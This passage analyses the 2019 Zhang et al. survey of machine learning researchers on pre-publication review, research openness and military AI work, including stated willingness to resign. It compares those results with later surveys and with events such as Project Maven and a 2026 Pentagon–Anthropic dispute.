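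In the UCL sample, 51% agreed that AGI is inevitable. About 5% of those who agreed named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who disagreed.

### Review before publication

Researchers who took the 2019 survey may have had in mind a prominent case of withheld research that was in the news. Earlier that year, OpenAI had announced GPT-2, a model that generates text, but released only a smaller version with the paper, citing concerns about "malicious purposes". It released the full model eight months later, after the survey had closed.

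Zhang and colleagues asked whether machine learning institutions, including companies, governments and universities, should practise "pre-publication review". They defined this as a strong norm or policy of discussing the ethics of publication when work has some chance of doing harm. The discussion had to meet three conditions:

- **Informed:** it includes the lead and senior authors.
- **Substantive:** it lasts at least an hour.
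- **Serious:** it can lead to real decisions, such as leaving out part of the research.

The definition of pre-publication review requires little. A research team could meet it by talking among themselves for an hour and then publishing everything. It requires no outside reviewer and doesn't settle who decides whether work might do harm. Agreement with it is therefore weak evidence that researchers would accept a body with power to block their papers. However, the review question included an instruction to consider how much of researchers' time review would take, and the safety question had no such instruction.

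Of 373 respondents, 76 strongly agreed and 147 somewhat agreed, a total of 59.8%. Zhang and colleagues report 59% because they added two rounded percentages. Another 126 (34%) disagreed, 54 of them strongly, and 24 (6%) did not know. The 95% interval for agreement is about 55% to 65%.

The answer scale had no neutral option, so people with no firm view had to agree, disagree or choose "I don't know". On the safety question, 24% chose the middle answer. If the same share had done so here, drawn proportionally from those who "somewhat" agreed and disagreed, about 44% would have agreed, short of a majority, and about 26% would have disagreed.

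Nonresponse bias could have a similar effect. The response rate was 17%, so if fewer than 48% of the non-respondents agree, there is no majority among all the invited researchers.

In the abstract of the journal paper, Zhang and colleagues claimed a "strong majority" for both safety research and pre-publication review. In their 2022 extended abstract, they kept that phrase for safety research but wrote only "a majority" for review, which describes the data better.

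Researchers who were more familiar with AI safety research, and those who wanted it prioritized more, tended to support review before publication more strongly. On a scale from −2 to 2, support was roughly 0.15 points higher for each step of familiarity and 0.25 points higher for each step of priority. Zhang and colleagues interpret the review results as a sign that researchers are interested in addressing misuse of their work. Part of the pattern may arise because people who tend to agree with worthy-sounding proposals would probably support both safety research and review.

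In 2020 the NeurIPS conference required authors to submit statements on the impact of their work for the first time. It also rejected four papers on ethical grounds after ethics advisers reviewed them. Zhang and colleagues call this a form of pre-publication review. It differs from what their respondents had endorsed a year earlier, because outsiders judged finished papers and the conference could reject them.

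### What researchers think they should share

Zhang and colleagues also asked how openly researchers should share seven parts of their work. The scale ran from 0 ("it doesn't matter") to 5 ("it must be shared every time"). A 3 meant that researchers "are encouraged to share", and a 4 meant that they need "a very strong reason not to share".

| Part of the research | Mean score | Ratings | "Must be shared every time" |
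|---|---|---|---|
| High-level description of methods | 4.81 | 172 | 84% |
| Results | 4.63 | 174 | 74% |
| Detailed description of methods | 4.52 | 161 | 66% |
| Algorithms | 4.30 | 153 | – |
| Code | 3.74 | 143 | 27% |
| Training data | 3.54 | 173 | 16% |
| Trained model | 3.46 | 143 | 22% |

Researchers thus hold firmer views about sharing ideas than about sharing the materials others need to repeat or reuse the work. Zhang and colleagues give 22%, the figure for the trained model, as the low end of the range, but their chart shows 16% for training data.

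Zhang et al. also conclude that researchers want sharing of code, data and models "encouraged but not required". This understates the support for openness. For the trained model, 31% said that researchers need a very strong reason not to share and 22% said that it must always be shared, which makes a majority of 53%. The same two groups total 56% for training data and 58% for code. Most respondents thus treated openness as the default and allowed exceptions. OpenAI claimed such an exception when it argued for holding back GPT-2.

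The survey did not measure how many respondents would have accepted that claim, because its scale had no option for people who think researchers should sometimes keep a model private. Someone who considered a release dangerous could only choose a low score, as could someone who didn't care either way.

Support for openness and support for review seem to be compatible. Respondents who most strongly supported safety research were more likely to want a discussion before publication, but there is no sign that they wanted less published in general. Neither familiarity with safety research nor wanting more of it predicted how openly respondents thought researchers should share their work.

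Views on sharing trained models varied by region of first degree. Researchers educated in Asia gave a mean of 4.04 (45 people), compared with 3.29 for Europe (41) and 3.16 for North America (34). The gap of 0.88 between Asia and North America has a standard error of √(0.15² + 0.18²) = 0.23. It is almost four standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, even allowing for the number of possible comparisons. The 18 respondents educated in China averaged 3.67, which implies a mean of about 4.3 for the other 27 educated in Asia, so China does not account for the gap. The survey does not explain the gap. Researchers from places with fewer large laboratories may depend more on models that others release, but many of the respondents educated in Asia were working in the West.

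Differences by workplace were smaller. Academics gave trained models 3.54 and industry researchers gave them 3.05. Industry researchers also gave lower scores to training data, algorithms and code, but none of these differences was significant. The pattern still fits the idea that companies want to protect the parts of their research that competitors could use.

The UCL survey asked about openness five years later, when access to advanced models had become a commercial and political question. Most of its respondents agreed that "advanced AI models should be open-source". Comparing them with the 22% who in 2019 insisted on sharing the trained model every time could exaggerate any shift towards openness, because people can agree that models "should" be open without ruling out every exception. A better comparison is with the 53% who demanded at least a very strong reason for not sharing the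 model. O'Donovan and colleagues also did not define "open-source", which can mean releasing only the model or releasing its code and training data too.

Training data may be a special case, because it often belongs to someone else. A quarter of the UCL respondents thought AI companies should be free to train on any publicly available text or images, while more than 65% wanted companies to get creators' explicit permission or let them opt out. Researchers with such views might hesitate to insist that everyone publish their datasets, though the 2019 survey did not ask why people gave training data a low score.

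Most respondents in the UCL sample favoured open models, but they were mostly academics, so this support comes largely from people who do not decide whether the most advanced models are released. O'Donovan and colleagues expect that as companies come to dominate AI research, their interests will encourage secrecy.

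## Military uses of AI and what researchers said they would do

Zhang and colleagues asked whether researchers should work on three military and intelligence uses of AI at all, whereas their questions about publication covered only what researchers should share about work they did. Each respondent judged two of the three uses, for the country where they did research. A researcher in Toronto, for example, judged work for Canada's military or intelligence agencies.

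The questionnaire described lethal autonomous weapons as systems that can target and fire on their own once a human has activated them. It described surveillance technologies as tools to help intelligence agencies analyse more images, video, sound and text, and logistics algorithms as a way to improve how the military stores, buys and transports things such as weapons and food.

| Answer | Lethal autonomous weapons | Surveillance | Logistics |
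|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly oppose | 58% | 20% | 6% |
| Somewhat oppose | 16% | 21% | 8% |
| Neither | 14% | 26% | 36% |
| Somewhat support | 7% | 22% | 24% |
| Strongly support | 1% | 7% | 20% |
| Don't know or no answer | 5% | 5% | 6% |
| Mean, from −2 to 2 | −1.30 | −0.27 | 0.46 |
| People asked | 306 | 289 | 281 |

Of the 306 researchers asked about work on autonomous weapons, 226 (74%) opposed it and 22 (7%) supported it, only two of them strongly. This was the most lopsided result in this part of the survey. Nonresponse bias is less of a threat here than for pre-publication review, because a majority of all invited researchers would oppose the work if at least about 45% of the non-respondents did.

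The average response on surveillance was close to neutral, but only a quarter of respondents were neutral, while 41% were opposed and 28% were in favour. Some of this disagreement may come from the question, which didn't specify whether the agencies would be watching foreign armies or their own citizens.

Supporters of AI work on military logistics outnumbered opponents by three to one. Most respondents therefore did not object to every kind of military work, even though they gave militaries some of the lowest trust scores in the survey.

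### Differences by education and workplace

The table gives mean scores by place of first degree, with the number of people in brackets. The row for Asia includes China.

| First degree | Lethal autonomous weapons | Surveillance | Logistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | −1.24 (65) | −0.34 (65) | 0.77 (68) |
| Europe | −1.46 (83) | −0.52 (67) | 0.22 (62) |
| China | −0.89 (41) | 0.21 (43) | 0.38 (40) |
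| Asia | −1.13 (101) | −0.03 (101) | 0.53 (92) |

On average, all these groups opposed weapons work and supported logistics work. The China-educated group leaned slightly in favour of surveillance work, while the Europe-educated group leaned against it. That gap of 0.73 is about three times its standard error of √(0.20² + 0.14²) = 0.24. The gap between the China-educated and US-educated groups on weapons is only 1.5 standard errors and could easily be due to chance.

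Many researchers in the China-educated group were probably answering about work for American or European agencies, so their answers don't show support for the Chinese state.

Industry researchers opposed weapons work about as strongly as academics did (−1.29 versus −1.31). They opposed surveillance work more strongly (−0.54 versus −0.19), though with 77 industry researchers the difference is only a little over two standard errors.

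### Would a third of researchers resign?

Respondents who opposed a use were then asked which actions, if any, they would take if their own organisation decided to research the technology. They could choose as many as they liked.

| Action | Opponents of weapons work (225) | Opponents of surveillance work (115) | Opponents of logistics work (40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actively avoid working on the project | 75% | 74% | 73% |
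| Express concern to a superior | 69% | 72% | 63% |
| Sign a petition | 61% | 62% | 53% |
| Resign or threaten to resign | 42% | 27% | 18% |
| Join a public protest | 40% | 34% | 23% |
| Speak out publicly to the media or online | 34% | 36% | 23% |
| Speak out anonymously | 34% | 33% | 25% |
| Nothing | 1% | 3% | 8% |

In the survey's best-known result, 42% of the 225 researchers who opposed weapons work said they would resign or threaten to resign. That is about 94 people, or 31% of the 306 who were asked about weapons (95% interval about 26% to 36%). The appendix counts 226 opponents in one table and 225 in another, but the difference doesn't affect the result.

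The main problem with this figure is that the survey offered "resign or threaten to resign" as a single option. Someone who threatens to resign is bargaining, and may hope never to do it. Zhang and colleagues report the combined wording accurately, but their data don't show how many respondents meant that they would actually resign.

Most respondents worked in academia, so the question also didn't closely match their situation. A university is unlikely to decide as an institution to research autonomous weapons, and a student can't resign the way an employee can. Industry researchers were the most likely to face the choice, but the paper doesn't break down these answers by workplace.

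Respondents did not have to act on their answers, and in a survey about ethics, saying they would resign may have felt like the right answer. However, machine learning researchers can easily find other jobs, which makes the threat more believable than it would be in a profession with few vacancies.

Differences in the answers about the three uses suggest that respondents thought about them. Opponents of each use were about equally willing to avoid the project, but the share who would resign or threaten to do so rose from 18% for logistics to 27% for surveillance and 42% for weapons. Respondents who only wanted to look principled would have had less reason to distinguish between the uses. Part of the rise reflects how strongly people felt, since 79% of the opponents of weapons work were strongly opposed, compared with 49% of the opponents of surveillance work. The logistics figure comes from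 only seven people.

More opponents of weapons work said they would resign or threaten to resign (42%) than said they would speak out publicly (34%). At least some would therefore resign, or threaten to, without speaking out publicly.

### Project Maven

The survey also asked about Google employees' protest against Project Maven, which *"Cool Projects" or "Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?"* (Aiken, Kagan and Page, 2020) describes. The US Defense Department launched the project in 2017 to develop computer vision, software that detects and classifies objects in images, and Google had an 18-month contract to work on it. In 2018 thousands of employees signed a letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, saying that "Google should not be in the business of war". Employees also staged a walkout, and several resigned. Google then announced that it would not renew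 the contract and would not support the use of AI in weapons.

Zhang and colleagues asked 453 respondents whether they supported Google's decision not to renew its Project Maven contract with the US Department of Defense. Of these, 267 (59%) supported the decision, 171 of them strongly, and 43 (9%) opposed it. Another 23% were neutral, and the rest did not know or did not answer.

The wording probably favoured the decision. Respondents read that some employees had "voiced ethical concerns" but were given no argument for the contract, such as protecting soldiers or reducing mistakes in identifying targets. If the questions appeared in the order printed in the appendix, most respondents had also just been asked about lethal autonomous weapons, and many had been choosing ways to protest against them. However, the description of Maven was mild. It mentioned algorithms "to support military operations"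 but left out the employees' fear that the military would use the software for targeting. A more balanced question might have moved some supporters into the neutral group, but a great many respondents would have had to change their minds to overturn a ratio of six to one.

Respondents' views on Maven were closely related to their views on weapons. A regression on the 306 people who answered both questions gives:

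support for Google's withdrawal = 0.388 − 0.469 × W

W is support for research on autonomous weapons. Both W and support for the withdrawal are measured from −2 (strongly oppose) to 2 (strongly support). For someone strongly opposed to weapons research, the equation predicts 0.388 + 0.938 = 1.33, between "somewhat" and "strongly" supporting the withdrawal, and for someone neutral it predicts 0.39, slightly in favour. The relationship hardly changes after controlling for gender, education and workplace. This relationship suggests that many respondents saw Maven as a step towards autonomous weapons, although the contract was for image recognition.

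### Are AI professionals opposed to working with the Pentagon?

Aiken and colleagues surveyed 160 AI professionals at US companies between March and May 2020 for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Of those surveyed, 38% felt positive about working on AI projects funded by the Defense Department, nearly 40% were neutral, and less than a quarter were negative. They argue that this casts doubt on the idea that the industry is unwilling to work with the military, a conclusion that seems to conflict with the 2019 results.

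The two surveys' results are more consistent than they first appear, because the CSET question covered every kind of project the Defense Department might fund. The 2019 question about logistics, the least warlike of the three uses, produced a similar split, with 44% in favour, 36% neutral and 14% opposed. Zhang and colleagues also consider the two sets of results consistent.

An experiment in the CSET survey supports this reading. Aiken and colleagues described a hypothetical contract to each respondent and varied its purpose. 86% were willing to work on predicting extreme weather for disaster relief in the United States, and 42% were willing to work on augmented reality headsets that would make US soldiers more effective in battle. Only 19 people saw the version with headsets for US soldiers, so the 95% interval around that 42% runs from about 20% to 64%. But Aiken and colleagues found a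 statistically significant difference in average willingness between humanitarian and battlefield projects. The headsets are also a much milder military use of AI than weapons that pick their own targets.

They also asked what people would do if their employer bid for the contract. Across all versions, 36% said they would express interest in joining the project, 24% would do nothing and 20% would avoid working on it. For the battlefield projects, avoiding the work was the most common choice, as it was among the opponents in the 2019 survey.

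Of the researchers who gave a reason against Pentagon work in their own words, 59% mentioned doing harm. When choosing from a list of benefits, researchers most often picked the chance to work on interesting problems. A majority said they would be more willing to do Pentagon work if the money were for basic research only.

The CSET survey has a much lower response rate, 4%, and Aiken and colleagues call it only a first step. They removed the references to defence and national security from some invitations, a check the 2019 team did not report, and found no discernible difference in the response rate. This is mild evidence that people did not decide whether to answer based on their feelings about the military.

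### Later surveys

The 2024 UCL survey asked how governments should change their funding for different areas of AI. O'Donovan and colleagues report clear preferences for healthcare and education and "much weaker enthusiasm for military AI". This fits the 2019 results but adds little to them, because a researcher may think that hospitals need the money more without objecting to a colleague working for the army. The question also didn't separate weapons from logistics.

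The general public seems to be more permissive. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a survey of 9,000 people, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Germany and Taiwan. In January 2026, respondents rated from 1 to 7 how appropriate six military uses of AI were. The uses ranged from analysing satellite images to a defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention.

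The fully autonomous system got the lowest rating in every country, so the public and the 2019 researchers agree about which use is worst, but they disagree about whether it is acceptable. Jungherr and colleagues write that its average rating fell below the midpoint only in the United Kingdom, at 3.89. (They give the midpoint as 3.5, but 3.89 is above that, and the midpoint of a scale from 1 to 7 is 4.) In the other eight countries the average was on the approving side, whereas three-quarters of the 2019 researchers were opposed.

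Several differences between the surveys could account for this. Jungherr and colleagues described a defence system rather than an offensive one, which they acknowledge is a gentler test, and they asked about the military using it rather than researchers building it. In the more than six years between the surveys, Russia also invaded Ukraine, where autonomous drones have become an important part of the country's defence. Researchers may also have become more accepting, which the 2019 data cannot rule out.

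They found that the best predictor of public support for military AI was the belief that AI benefits society. Each extra point on the scale for that belief went with 0.45 more points of support, compared with 0.17 for a hawkish outlook. AI researchers tend to be more optimistic about AI than the public. In the UCL survey, 87% thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, compared with 57% of the UK public in an official survey. If the same relationship held among researchers, they should be more willing than the public to accept military AI, which makes their opposition more surprising.

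Researchers may know more about how such systems fail, or feel responsible for what they might build. Moral objections may also matter more for this use. Among the public, the belief that machines should never make life-and-death decisions was almost unrelated to support for the six uses taken together, but it predicted lower support for the fully autonomous system.

### What companies and their staff have done

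Staff protest worked against Maven, but a protest at Microsoft the same year failed. Employees called on the company to drop its bid for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud computing project. According to Aiken and colleagues, Microsoft kept its bid and won the contract in October 2019, the month the survey closed.

In February 2025, Google removed from its AI principles the pledge not to pursue weapons, or surveillance that violates international norms. A majority of the 2019 respondents had supported the company's withdrawal from Maven, but their support gave them no control over its later decisions.

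In 2026 the Pentagon had a dispute with Anthropic, the maker of the AI model Claude, over autonomous weapons and surveillance, the two uses that the 2019 respondents opposed most. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), an unsigned summary of a court opinion, reports that Anthropic's contracts prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans, while the Pentagon demanded the right to use it for any lawful purpose. Huamani (2026) reports in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to back down, and the government designated the company a supply chain risk.

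Anthropic brought challenges in two courts, with opposite results. In August a California judge called the designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon on a separate designation, made under a different rule. The majority held that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it performing tasks the Pentagon considered authorised. Huamani reports that this ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and barring its use in defence work.

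Anthropic then asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). The request still appeared undecided on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it.

OpenAI, by contrast, signed a deal with the Pentagon in February 2026. Euronews (2026) describes the deal as allowing "unfettered use" of the company's AI in military operations, and reports that a proposed boycott of ChatGPT, called "QuitGPT", surged in popularity afterwards. The boycott was aimed at customers, so it is weak evidence of what researchers will do.

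### Why protests can't test the 31%

Comparing these events with the survey doesn't show whether researchers kept their word, for several reasons. This is true even at Google, where thousands signed a letter and several people resigned, which looks like far less than the survey's 31%.

Google employed tens of thousands of people, most of whom were not AI researchers, while the survey covered authors at two machine learning conferences. Calculating a percentage comparable to the survey's would require knowing how many such authors worked at Google and how many of them resigned or threatened to.

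The work also differed, because the 31% applies to an employer that has decided to research lethal autonomous weapons, while Maven was a computer vision contract and JEDI was a cloud computing contract. Anthropic's management refused the Pentagon's terms, so its researchers did not have to choose between their jobs and their objections. OpenAI's researchers were closer to the situation in the question, but supplying a general-purpose model to the military is not the same as deciding to research autonomous weapons.

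A successful protest also removes the reason to resign. Google gave up the Maven contract, so nobody can know how many more people would have left if it had continued. A count of protest resignations would also miss anyone who objects but leaves quietly for another job, or who never joins a company that does military work. Private threats to resign rarely become public.

The survey combined resigning and threatening to resign in one answer, so even a perfect count of resignations would not show whether researchers did what they said they would do. Suppose a company employs 1,000 researchers with the same views as the respondents and starts a weapons programme. About 310 of them would have chosen that answer. If all 310 threatened to leave but stayed, they would all have done what they said. Testing the answer properly would require following the same researchers into such a situation and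 recording their threats and departures separately.
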